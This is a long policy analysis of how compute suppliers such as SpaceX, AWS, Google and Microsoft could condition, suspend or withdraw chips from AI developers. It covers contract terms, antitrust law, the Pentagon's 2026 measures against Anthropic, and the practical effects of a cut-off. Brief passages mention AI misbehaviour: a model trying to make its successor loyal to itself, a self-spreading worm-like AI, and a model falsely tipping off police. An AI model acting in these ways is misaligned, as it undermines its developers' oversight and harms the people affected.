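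SpaceX's expansion plans could make it harder to rent out the chips again. It had about 1.7 gigawatts of compute at the end of September, and Musk expects to add around 10 more in 2027. If he succeeds, SpaceX will be looking for customers for the new machines while it looks for a replacement for Anthropic. If SpaceX wanted the old chips for its own training, the faults at Colossus 1 would reduce their value, though the faults matter less for running a finished model.

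The revenue figures also suggest that SpaceX depends on Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly accounted for 34.5% of third-quarter revenue, while 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* puts the next-largest customer's share at 16.6%. Stanciuc notes that SpaceX's AI unit made its first profit that quarter. In the first quarter, before the Anthropic deal, it had lost almost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million.

Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, reports that SpaceX now gets more than half its revenue from renting compute to Anthropic and Google. This can't be true of the third quarter, because no customer other than the two largest provided more than 10% of revenue. But it is roughly right for December, when Musk expects SpaceX's annual revenue rate to pass $100 billion. At full rates, Anthropic and Google would together pay about $48 billion a year.

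Udinmwen also reports that Musk has pushed aside internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine, and has warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting chips. SpaceX apparently earns more by renting out its chips than by using them for some of its own products. For now, this makes SpaceX less likely to take the chips back for its own use. It also makes SpaceX less likely to give up that income by withdrawing them over safety, unless chips are so scarce that another customer could replace Anthropic almost at once.

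### Contract terms that could limit hold-up

A longer notice period for commercial withdrawals would deal with the problem most directly. A contract might require 12 months' notice if the supplier wanted the chips for itself or for a higher bidder, but allow much faster withdrawal over a serious safety breach. A developer that had done nothing wrong would then have time to replace its compute. But the supplier might claim that a commercial withdrawal was for safety reasons, so an arbitrator would have to decide which it was.

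Arbitration would work better if the supplier couldn't profit from a false accusation. The contract could require any extra rent from a replacement customer to go into an account that neither company controls. If SpaceX withdrew over safety and rented the chips to someone else at 110%, the extra $310 million a month would stay in that account until the arbitrator ruled. The money would then go to Anthropic as compensation if the accusation was unfounded, or could pay for independent safety research if it was justified.

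A price cap is simpler but easier to evade. If the contract limited any increase on renewal to 10%, SpaceX could ask Anthropic for at most $3.41 billion a month, far below the $6.2 billion in Palihapitiya's example. But in a severe shortage, SpaceX might refuse to renew and sell to someone who would pay more. A cap therefore needs limits on the supplier's right to leave.

Refunds and termination fees make a supplier pay for leaving early. SpaceX has accepted such a fee before. It disclosed that, under its April 2026 agreements with the coding company Cursor, it would have owed $10 billion in total if it had ended its option to buy Cursor, or if Cursor had ended the option because of a material breach by SpaceX. The agreement also entitled SpaceX to notice of a breach and a chance to fix it. The Anthropic agreements apparently carry no penalty for leaving early.

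Even a large fee may not stop hold-up in a severe shortage. A fee of three months' rent on the Anthropic deal would be $9.3 billion, but if SpaceX could double the rent by leaving and signing again, it would recover the fee in three months and keep the extra rent after that. A long period in which the supplier can't leave for commercial reasons would protect the developer better. The October amendments provided a little of this protection by moving the first possible notice to 2027, but they bind Anthropic for the same period.

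A supplier that ends the contract for a justified safety reason should pay much less. It should refund any rent paid in advance for compute it no longer provides, but it shouldn't owe a termination fee. SpaceX would hesitate even longer to stop a dangerous model if doing so cost it another $9.3 billion.

These terms would be easiest to get before signing, when the developer can still go elsewhere. A company as short of compute as Anthropic was in the spring of 2026 might accept almost any exit clause. Spreading orders over several suppliers may protect such a company better than a well-drafted contract. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to its cloud suppliers. Dividing orders among them makes hold-up by any one supplier less damaging, but it also weakens any one supplier's threat to withdraw compute over safety.

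### Should safer developers pay less?

Insurers charge careful customers less because they expect to pay out less. A compute supplier could do the same, but the discount would be small. Suppose Larkfield's model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs its supplier $1 billion. The supplier's expected loss is $10 million a year. If better safety halves the chance of an accident, that loss falls by $5 million, or about half a percent of Larkfield's $923 million rent.

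A discount of half a percent is unlikely to change how Larkfield behaves. A 5% discount would be worth $46 million a year and could pay for a lot of testing, but it would cost the supplier about nine times what the supplier would save. The supplier might still offer it for its reputation. Otherwise the money would have to come from someone who values the benefit to everyone else, in practice a government.

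A discount also needs a standard that someone can check. If a supplier gave a discount for "good values", it could favour companies it liked, which might raise questions of competition law. It could even raise its normal price by 5% and then give most customers the discount. Developers that failed the standard would pay more, but safe ones would be no better off.

A refundable deposit seems better than a discount. Larkfield would pay the normal rent and put another 5% into an independent account. It would get the money back each year if auditors confirmed that it had run the agreed tests and reported its incidents on time. If Larkfield failed to do so, the money shouldn't go to the supplier, because the supplier would then profit from finding fault. The refund also shouldn't depend on how few incidents Larkfield found.

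A small developer may not have $46 million to set aside as a deposit. The percentage could be lower for smaller orders, which are less likely to produce the most dangerous models. For Anthropic, 5% of the October rent would be about $1.9 billion a year. Losing that much would matter to its managers, and taking it away would not disconnect any customers.

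## Can conditions be applied fairly to competing developers?

A supplier that also builds AI may gain customers by cutting off a rival. SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic and also sells Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. If SpaceX withdrew the chips and 5% of Anthropic's monthly revenue of $5.7 billion moved to Grok, SpaceX would take in an extra $285 million a month. That would nearly offset the $310 million a month it would lose by renting the chips to someone else at 90% of the old price. Grok has struggled to attract users, so 5% may be too high, but even a smaller gain would give SpaceX a reason to judge Claude harshly.

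Suppliers that own part of a developer have a reason to be lenient with it. Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic while renting compute to it. Google's Gemini models also compete with Anthropic's Claude, so Google has reasons to be both lenient and harsh.

A supplier that judged a rival's safety could learn secrets from the rival's test results and incident reports, such as what its next model can do and when it will be ready. Outside auditors could examine this material instead and tell the supplier only whether the developer had met the conditions.

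### Satellites and data centres

In one of the posts that Willison recorded, Musk compared renting out compute to launching competitors' satellites on fair terms. SpaceX has launched satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, which both compete with its Starlink network. These launches are decent evidence that SpaceX will serve a rival that pays.

However, SpaceX loses its power over a rival's satellite once the satellite leaves the rocket. OneWeb's experience with Russia illustrates this. In March 2022 the Russian space agency refused to launch 36 OneWeb satellites unless the British government sold its stake in the company and OneWeb guaranteed that the military wouldn't use them. OneWeb abandoned that launch and switched to other rockets, including SpaceX's, but the more than 400 satellites that Russian rockets had already put into orbit kept working. A compute supplier, by contrast, can switch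 off a customer's machines on any day of the contract, so a Starlink subscription would have been a closer comparison than a launch.

Launches also differ in who judges the customer. A launch company checks that a satellite won't damage the rocket, while the Federal Aviation Administration reviews whether an American launch's payload would endanger public safety or national security. SpaceX didn't have to decide whether OneWeb was good for humanity, but under Musk's policy for compute, it would make that judgment about AI developers it both supplies and competes with.

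### Would the supplier's own models have to pass?

Musk's conditions cover companies that SpaceX supplies, and he didn't say whether Grok would have to meet them too. Grok has had serious failures. In July 2025 it posted praise of Adolf Hitler on X, and in January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people. Few would call either failure harm to humanity, but SpaceX would find it hard to justify cutting off Claude for something comparable while leaving Grok running.

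Telecoms regulators dealt with a similar problem at BT, which owned the telephone lines that its British competitors needed to reach their customers. From 2006 its network division, Openreach, had to offer many of its products to competitors on the same terms, and through the same ordering systems, as to BT's own retail business. A similar rule for SpaceX would make its data centre division withhold chips for Grok's next training run until auditors had tested Grok against the standard they used for Claude. SpaceX would then be less likely to set an unreasonable condition, because it would have to meet it too. It might still choose a standard that its own models could pass easily, so someone else should write it.

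### When one supplier refuses

Competition law limits what a supplier can do to a rival, but it would probably not help Anthropic much, because American law generally lets a company choose its customers. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), with an exception for companies trying to create or keep a monopoly.

The most favorable precedent for a developer is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner tickets even at the full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up a profitable arrangement, apparently to hurt its smaller rival. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court rejected a claim that Verizon had given rivals poor access to its telephone network, and described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near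 the limit of liability.

If SpaceX ended a contract worth $3.1 billion a month and damaged a competitor, its conduct would look a little like Aspen's. A supplier that gives up money for safety may therefore look as if it is doing so to hurt a rival. But Anthropic would also have to show that SpaceX had monopoly power or a dangerous probability of getting it. Five other companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so a court would probably reject the claim on that point.

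The European Union is stricter with dominant companies. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a chemical maker that stopped supplying an ingredient to a drug company because it wanted to make the drug itself. The Court was more cautious in *Bronner* (1998), where a newspaper wanted to use a competitor's home-delivery service. It held that a refusal is abusive only if it would probably eliminate all competition from the customer, has no objective justification, and denies the customer a product or service it can't do without.

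In 2025 the Court relaxed the last requirement for digital platforms that their owners have opened to other companies. Google had kept an electric-car charging app off Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The Court said such a refusal could be abusive even if the app could survive without the platform, but that Google could justify it if admitting the app would compromise the platform's security. A compute supplier might argue for a similar exception when a customer's model is dangerous. The rule and the exception matter only if the supplier is dominant, and SpaceX isn't dominant in compute.

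### When several suppliers refuse together

A developer that loses one supplier can go to another, so a cut-off would work better if the main suppliers acted together. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors much more than it restricts a supplier acting alone. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association tested gas burners and gave its seal of approval to those that passed. The maker of a rejected burner complained that the tests weren't objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. If cloud companies agreed to supply only developers that had passed a test their own AI divisions had helped to write, a rejected developer could make almost the same complaint.

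Good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Court struck down a rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers against competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was unreasonable. The Court became more flexible about joint refusals to deal in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), in which a buying cooperative had expelled a member. Such a refusal is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something its target needs to compete. A group that owned most of the world's AI compute would probably meet that test.

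European law also prohibits most agreements of this kind, but allows some whose benefits outweigh the loss of competition. In 1999 the European Commission accepted, partly because of the environmental benefits, an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient machines. Compute suppliers could argue that keeping dangerous AI models offline benefits the public too. They would have to show that a joint refusal was necessary and left enough competition, which would be harder if the refusal shut a developer out completely.

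A current American lawsuit tests a related question, whether competing developers may agree to slow down together. In September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the alleged agreement largely took shape on September 12, when Anthropic's Amodei published an essay calling for a joint slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say slower progress will make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress or the White House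 for regulation.

The subscribers may lose, since a few public statements of support fall short of a binding plan. A developer that several suppliers had refused would have a stronger case. It could name the decision that harmed it and count its lost sales, and if it won, American antitrust law would entitle it to three times its losses. Under the subscribers' theory, each supplier could still independently refuse a dangerous developer, and all of them could ask the government to require such refusals.

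Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. His essay, as quoted by Huamani, said it would help if the government would mediate "or at least enable" talks between the companies. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work didn't have to wait for one. A waiver limited to talks might let suppliers warn one another about a dangerous customer, but it wouldn't necessarily let them agree to refuse that customer.

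*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make a government lawsuit less likely, and it might be enough for companies that only want to compare safety methods. It wouldn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers or a rejected developer, from suing. Suppliers would need stronger protection to refuse a developer jointly. The Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, already gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. A simpler solution would be a statute that requires every supplier to refuse unlicensed developers, because then the suppliers wouldn't need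 to agree on anything.

### Small, self-supplied and foreign developers

The same standard can burden some developers more than others. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. For Larkfield, which rents 20,000 chips for about $923 million a year, that adds 0.2% to the rent. A start-up renting 200 chips at the same price per chip pays about $9.2 million a year, so the audit adds 22%. The start-up may also have no lawyer or security team to prepare for it.

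A supplier could exempt small orders, accept a simpler audit for them or scale the fee to the size of the order. Exemption makes sense for most start-ups, because few of them can train a leading model on 200 chips. The few that build small but dangerous systems, such as a specialised model for designing viruses, should not be exempt. Their conditions should depend on what the model does, and a public body could help pay for the tests.

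Developers with their own data centres, such as Google DeepMind, largely escape conditions set by compute suppliers. Conditions on rented compute also give other developers a reason to build their own data centres. Only rich companies can do that, so the conditions might end up applying mostly to medium-sized developers. Legislators, unlike private suppliers, can avoid this by imposing the same requirements on anyone who trains a sufficiently large model, whoever owns the chips.

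Under the American export rule, a Chinese developer can't earn access to large amounts of compute by being careful. A French developer that rents from an American cloud company might have to pass one audit for the European AI Act and another for its supplier. It could fail the second for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance if French law stopped it from showing certain records to American auditors. Suppliers could accept audits done under foreign law that check the same things. A foreign developer would still have to trust that a refusal was based on safety and not American trade policy.

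### The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic

A government can also misuse power over a developer's suppliers. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, took several measures against Anthropic that could have made the company lose its cloud providers. The most detailed record is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

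American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other implies that it is essential.

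Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Renting out compute is a commercial activity, so under the order's plain wording Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have Pentagon contracts, would each have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The court found that the Pentagon could have enforced the order quietly by not giving new contracts to companies that disobeyed.

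The formal documents that followed were much narrower. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. A March 5 memorandum required the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and to extend the ban to defence contractors' contracts. A cloud company would have had to keep Claude out of its work for the Pentagon, but the formal designations did not require it to stop renting chips to Anthropic.

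| Measure | Demand on a cloud company with Pentagon contracts | Legal position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | None directly, but federal agencies had to stop using Claude | California court ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's order, February 27 | End all business with Anthropic, including renting it compute | California court ruled it unlawful, and the government conceded it had no basis in statute |
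| Designation under section 3252 | Keep Claude out of work on national security systems | California court ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under section 4713 | Keep Claude out of the Pentagon contracts it covers | Appeals court in Washington upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin blocked Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on March 26, and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, without first giving the company a fair hearing. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but dropped that argument after evidence that the company can't reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

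A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different result on the other designation. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held, two to one, that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt whether Claude would do what it was asked, and that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. The wording of the statutes may explain part of the difference. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while section 4713 concerns manipulation by "any person". The D.C. Circuit was also ruling on an exclusion from Pentagon work, which is far less drastic than a ban on all business.

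The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

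The Pentagon can reasonably argue that it needn't buy a product whose maker limits its use. Lin accepted that it could choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. But Hegseth's order went well beyond that by telling other companies whom they could deal with. It also reversed the purpose of conditional provision by threatening a developer's supply of compute after the developer kept safety restrictions the government wanted removed.

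The broad standard is worrying too. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the appeals court's hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every leading model. If unpredictability and a lack of trust are together enough to justify exclusion, officials can exclude any leading developer they choose to distrust. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, calls the decision troubling and says it creates uncertainty for contractors.

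A threat can do damage before anyone carries it out. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could harm its reputation however the courts rule (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A cloud company deciding whether to reserve hundreds of thousands of chips for a developer would have similar worries.

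### Uniform rules or case-by-case judgement

One way to reduce this kind of abuse is to give officials less to decide. The AI Futures Project points out that limits on compute do this because they apply to every leading developer. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but investigators would find this easier to prove, because the developer either used more compute than the rule allowed or didn't. Showing that an assessor was biased in calling a model safe is much harder.

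According to the project, however, judging each company's risk would work better than a uniform limit on compute if the assessors were competent and honest. Suppose a developer catches its current model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one. A uniform limit would slow the developer down, but the developer needs to withdraw the model and fix the problem before continuing, which case-by-case assessment can require. Case-by-case assessment can also reward a developer for choosing a safer design that needs ten times as much compute, whereas a uniform limit would make that design harder to use.

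Suppose Larkfield and a careless competitor each have 20,000 chips. Larkfield has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident each month and its competitor has a 2% chance, so the combined risk is about 2.1%. If halving a developer's compute halves its risk, a rule that halves it for both leaves a risk of about 1.05%. An assessor who stops only the careless developer leaves 0.1%, and one who stops only Larkfield by mistake leaves 2%. On these figures, an assessor does better than the uniform rule if they pick the careless developer more than half the time. An honest expert should manage that, but a government that wants to punish Larkfield for criticising it will pick Larkfield every time.

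Uniform rules can also be manipulated. Legislators can set a threshold just below the size of a company they dislike, or just above the size of one they favour. Officials can inspect one company every month and another once a year. These tricks are easier to notice than a biased safety assessment, because anyone can read the threshold and count the inspections.

A mixture of the two would probably work best. A fixed threshold would determine which developers to assess, and the law would set the same tests and maximum penalty for all of them. Several independent assessors would then judge the results. The AI Futures Project suggests averaging their estimates and giving each assessor the same weight for every company, so that officials couldn't rely on a harsh assessor for one developer and a lenient one for another. A developer could appeal, and the supplier would carry out the decision without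 judging a rival itself.

None of this would have prevented Hegseth's order of February 27, because he issued it without any statutory power. Anthropic had to sue to stop it, and the judge blocked it after 27 days. Rules about compute therefore need to protect suppliers as well as developers, for example by letting a cloud company keep serving a customer, without losing government contracts, until a court confirms an order to stop.

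## What happens when compute is withdrawn from a running AI system?

Suppose criminals are again using Larkfield's model to break into hospital networks, and an arbitrator has ruled that Larkfield's cloud company may cut off the compute. Thousands of innocent customers are also using the model. The cloud company must decide how much compute to cut off and how quickly, within the limits of its contract.

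Developers as large as Anthropic negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly confidential. But the big cloud companies publish their standard terms for other customers, and these are a fair guide to industry norms.

### From the decision to the deleted files

Under standard terms, a cloud company can usually decide to cut off a customer without an arbitrator. The customer agreement for Amazon's cloud business (AWS, 2026) allows suspension if AWS reasonably determines that a customer's use is a security risk to anyone else, or could expose AWS or a third party to liability. The attacks on the hospitals would easily qualify. AWS can also end the agreement immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be court orders. If Anthropic had been on those terms, a supplier anxious to please the Pentagon could have cut it off without waiting for a valid order.

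The provider then gives notice, which can be very short. AWS can suspend a customer as soon as it has notified them. Google normally gives customers 24 hours to correct a violation of its acceptable-use policy, according to its October 2025 terms (Google Cloud, 2025). ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a page from a service that tracks changes to such documents, shows the same rule in the October 2026 version. Larkfield couldn't count on those 24 hours, though, because another clause lets Google suspend a customer immediately for breaking its use restrictions, which include a ban on violating the acceptable-use policy. Microsoft's online subscription agreement, dated March 2019, requires Microsoft to give notice unless it reasonably believes it has to act immediately.

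The cloud company then refuses Larkfield's requests for more machines and stops it from starting new jobs on the machines it has. If there is time, Larkfield turns away new requests from its users while the model finishes the ones it has already begun.

Stopping a training run usually costs little, because developers routinely save copies of the unfinished model and lose only the work done since the last copy. If Larkfield saves a copy every hour, it loses at most 20,000 chip-hours on its 20,000 chips, worth about $105,000 at the $5.27 per chip-hour that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in June. An abrupt stop can do more damage when the model is carrying out a task for someone. If the model has moved half of a clinic's appointments to a new system, for example, the staff will have to work out which appointments were moved.

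According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google can suspend a single project, a collection of machines and storage that a customer has set up. The project's workloads shut down, its users lose access, and its owners receive an email explaining how to appeal. Google can also suspend the whole cloud account of a customer that keeps breaking the rules. Suspending a billing account stops everything attached to it.

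The stored files remain for a while. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and deletes it about 30 days later, though it deletes some storage much sooner. Microsoft can delete a customer's data if the customer hasn't fully fixed the problem 60 days after suspension. It is more lenient with customers who leave by choice, keeping their data for 90 days so that they can extract it. AWS gives customers 30 days to retrieve their data after an ordinary termination, but doesn't promise this if it ended the agreement over a breach.

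| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix a problem before suspension | None required | Usually 24 hours, but none in some cases | No fixed period |
| How much the company can suspend | Any part, or everything | Any part, or everything | The minimum necessary part |
| Ending the contract over a breach | After 30 days, or at once if the customer can't fix it | After 30 days, or at once if the customer can't fix it | After 60 days of suspension, or after more than two suspensions in a year |
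| Stored data after a breach | No promised time to retrieve it | Deletion process starts after nine months of suspension | Microsoft may delete it after 60 days of suspension |

Google recently gained the right to end a contract immediately, which ConductAtlas (2026) found in the terms Google revised in September 2026. Google can use this right when it reasonably determines that a customer's breach is incurable.

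Deleting the stored weights would achieve little, because Larkfield almost certainly has copies elsewhere. The files without a second copy more likely belong to Larkfield's customers, who may have uploaded documents or kept long records of their conversations with the model. Deletion could also destroy evidence of who attacked the hospitals. The cloud company should freeze the files until investigators have finished, but let innocent customers retrieve theirs. It has no good reason to open the weight files, especially if it sells a competing model.

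### Stopping an account or a model

Account-level enforcement cuts off all of a customer's access to a provider's machines. Heim and colleagues judged it highly feasible in 2024, since providers control the hardware and already do this often. Model-level enforcement stops one model while the customer's other work continues. Heim and colleagues judged this impossible at the time unless the provider looked directly at the customer's code or data, but thought it might become possible with some technical effort.

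A provider would have difficulty identifying a banned model because, from outside, models running on rented chips look much alike. It could calculate a short digital fingerprint of the banned model's weights and search for matching files. But it would have to read the customer's storage, and even a change to the weights too small to affect the model's behaviour would change the fingerprint.

Progress since 2024 has mainly involved models that cloud companies serve themselves. Many businesses use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft without renting chips. The cloud company then knows which model each customer is using and can stop offering it. Heim and colleagues had left such services out of their analysis. Google has also started looking for abuse. The *Google Cloud Terms Change Summary* shows that Google Cloud added a clause on generative AI safety in October 2024. The clause covers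 automated tools that look for misuse of Google's AI services, and it lets Google log a customer's prompts to check whether a violation occurred.

Their judgement still largely holds for rented machines. Google's standard terms let it review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation, so it could look for the misused model in Larkfield's account. But no large provider appears to have announced a reliable way to recognise a customer's model without looking inside the rented machines. Confidential computing could make the search harder, and would help only if Larkfield agreed to let the chips certify which model they were running.

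A simpler solution is to make Larkfield keep each model in a separate project and tell the cloud company which project holds which model. The cloud company could then suspend one project without reading any code. Larkfield might secretly move the model to another project, so auditors would have to check the labels periodically. But a developer that wants to protect the rest of its business has a good reason to label its projects honestly.

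Microsoft already enforces one rule in a similarly narrow way. It bars US police departments from using its Azure facial recognition services, and a customer that breaks the rule may immediately lose access to those services. Microsoft runs the services itself, so it doesn't have to search a customer's machines for them.

Heim and colleagues also list milder steps than closing an account. A provider could turn off only the workload that worries it, reduce the compute the customer can use, or fine the customer. It could also slow a customer's access until a regulator approves it.

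If the cloud company can identify the machines that serve the criminals, turning off the workload on those machines is clearly the best of these options. Reducing Larkfield's capacity from 20,000 chips to 15,000 is easier, because the cloud company doesn't need to know what any chip is doing. The reduction puts pressure on Larkfield but lets it decide what to run on the remaining 15,000. A fine keeps innocent users connected, but also the criminals, so it suits a late safety report much better than an attack in progress.

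Suspension can also be cheaper for the supplier than ending a contract. AWS says a suspended customer still owes the charges it incurs during the suspension. If SpaceX had a similar right, it could stop Claude for a week without losing the rent. This would make a threat to suspend more believable than a threat to end the contract, but also make an unjustified suspension more tempting.

### Why the misuse may continue

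The developer may move the work to another supplier. Anthropic has six main ones, according to Kahn's account of its registration statement: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda. Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that specialise in AI computing. The other four account for at least $389.9 billion of Anthropic's $475 billion or more in cloud commitments. Claude already runs on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as Nvidia's, so Anthropic can move at least some work between suppliers without rewriting its software first.

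A simple calculation shows how much difference one supplier can make. Assume that all the chips are interchangeable. Let *s* be the share of the developer's capacity that the supplier provides, and *u* the fraction of the total capacity that the developer's work needs. When the supplier leaves, 1 − *s* of the capacity remains, so

share of the work that continues = the smaller of 1 and (1 − *s*) ÷ *u*

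| Supplier's share, *s* | Fraction needed, *u* | Work that continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 79% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 62.5% |
| 1.00 | Any | None |

Withdrawing chips has an immediate effect only if the supplier's share is larger than the developer's spare capacity. In the first row, Larkfield might have 80,000 chips and need 56,000 for its work. If the cloud company takes back its 20,000, Larkfield still has 60,000 and nothing stops. The second row could be the same company at the busiest hour of the day. In the third, Larkfield has 40,000 chips and needs 32,000, so losing 20,000 leaves it 12,000 short.

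The calculation also depends on which work counts as necessary. Serving customers took only about a fifth of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026. If spending is a rough guide to chips, the company could have lost half its capacity and still served everyone by using research machines. Switching those machines over would have taken time, and some chips would have been poorly suited to the work, but criminals among the company's users might have noticed only a few days of slower service.

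Withdrawing compute can reduce safety if the developer responds by cutting safety research and keeping the misused service running. Suppose that of the 32,000 chips Larkfield needs, 16,000 serve customers, 12,000 help build its next model, and 4,000 are for safety research. With 20,000 left, Larkfield could end its safety research, keep serving every customer, including the criminals behind the attacks, and give the other 4,000 chips to the next model. A contract could require Larkfield to reserve a minimum number of chips for safety research, or to stop the misused service first. Either rule would need auditors, because the cloud company can't see how Larkfield uses chips that belong to someone else.

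Even if every large supplier withdrew, Larkfield or a thief could use another name to rent the few dozen chips that a single copy of the model may need. If Larkfield has published the weights, nobody can recall them, and people who downloaded them can run the model without Larkfield's account. Closing an account would also work poorly against the worm-like AI system that Heim and colleagues give as an example. By the time anyone noticed it, copies could be running in the accounts of people who had never heard of Larkfield.

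Some of the harm would remain in any case. The criminals would still have the patient records they had stolen, and any malicious program the model had already written for them would keep working, because an ordinary program can run without the model that wrote it.

### Attacks take hours and notice takes months

Notice periods are meant to give customers time to leave, so they are a bad tool for stopping an attack. AWS can end an agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, and so can Google Cloud for its computing services. SpaceX's ordinary right to end its agreements with Anthropic requires 90 days' notice. If criminals were using an AI system to break into one hospital network every hour, they would reach 720 networks in 30 days and 2,160 in 90. Even 24 hours' notice would let them reach 24. To limit the damage, a provider would need the right to suspend service quickly.

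Giving notice also gives a dishonest developer time to move its model elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy in under half an hour. Larkfield could therefore move its model even during Google's 24-hour warning. Finding enough chips to serve the public would take longer, but 90 days might be enough.

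Long notice makes more sense for slow failures. If Larkfield has skipped two rounds of safety tests but nobody is in immediate danger, 90 days' notice gives its customers time to find another model and Larkfield time to run the tests. The cloud company could combine the two approaches by suspending the dangerous workload at once and giving long notice before ending the rest of the contract.

A right to suspend service immediately is useless until someone discovers the problem. For most of the 81 days between Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police and Anthropic's call, a supplier able to switch off the machines within a minute would have had no reason to.

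### Hospitals, security teams and other users

A cut in capacity mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 0.1% of the requests to Larkfield's model come from criminals, and the cut stops 37.5% of all requests at random. Out of a million requests, it stops 375 from criminals and 374,625 from everyone else, or 999 legitimate requests for each request from a criminal. The real ratio could be worse, because a criminal's software can keep trying until a request succeeds, whereas a nurse may give up after the second attempt.

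Some of those users may be fighting the attack. A hospital's security team might use Larkfield's model to search thousands of alerts for signs of the intruder. If the cloud company stops the model, the defenders lose it at once, while the attackers may already have the programs they need. A total stop would help the hospitals only if the attackers depended on the model more than the defenders did.

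Cloud companies use their terms of service to try to keep the most dangerous uses off their machines. Google prohibits "high-risk activities", in which a failure of its services could be expected to cause death, injury or damage, and gives life support as an example. ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google extended its use restrictions to AI agents. If every customer obeyed these terms, suspending service should not kill anyone. But Larkfield may not know how its customers use the model, and a hospital can come to depend on a tool it first adopted for paperwork.

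The users also have little chance of compensation. A hospital that buys access from Larkfield has no contract with Larkfield's cloud company, so it would have to claim against Larkfield, which might be short of money after losing its compute. Larkfield itself could recover only a limited amount if the suspension turned out to be a mistake. AWS's standard terms exclude liability for lost profits and generally limit its other liability to what the customer paid for the services concerned in the previous 12 months.

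Users can partly protect themselves by keeping a second developer's model ready. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. A software company that has tested a replacement might switch within an hour, but a hospital may need weeks to check that a different model handles patient records properly, so it has to do that work before any emergency.

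The cloud company could also leave some chips running for essential users. In the example where Larkfield needs 32,000 chips, hospitals and security teams might need 2,000 of them. Larkfield would have to list these users in advance, because the cloud company doesn't know who they are. An auditor should approve the list, because Larkfield would be tempted to call every large customer essential.
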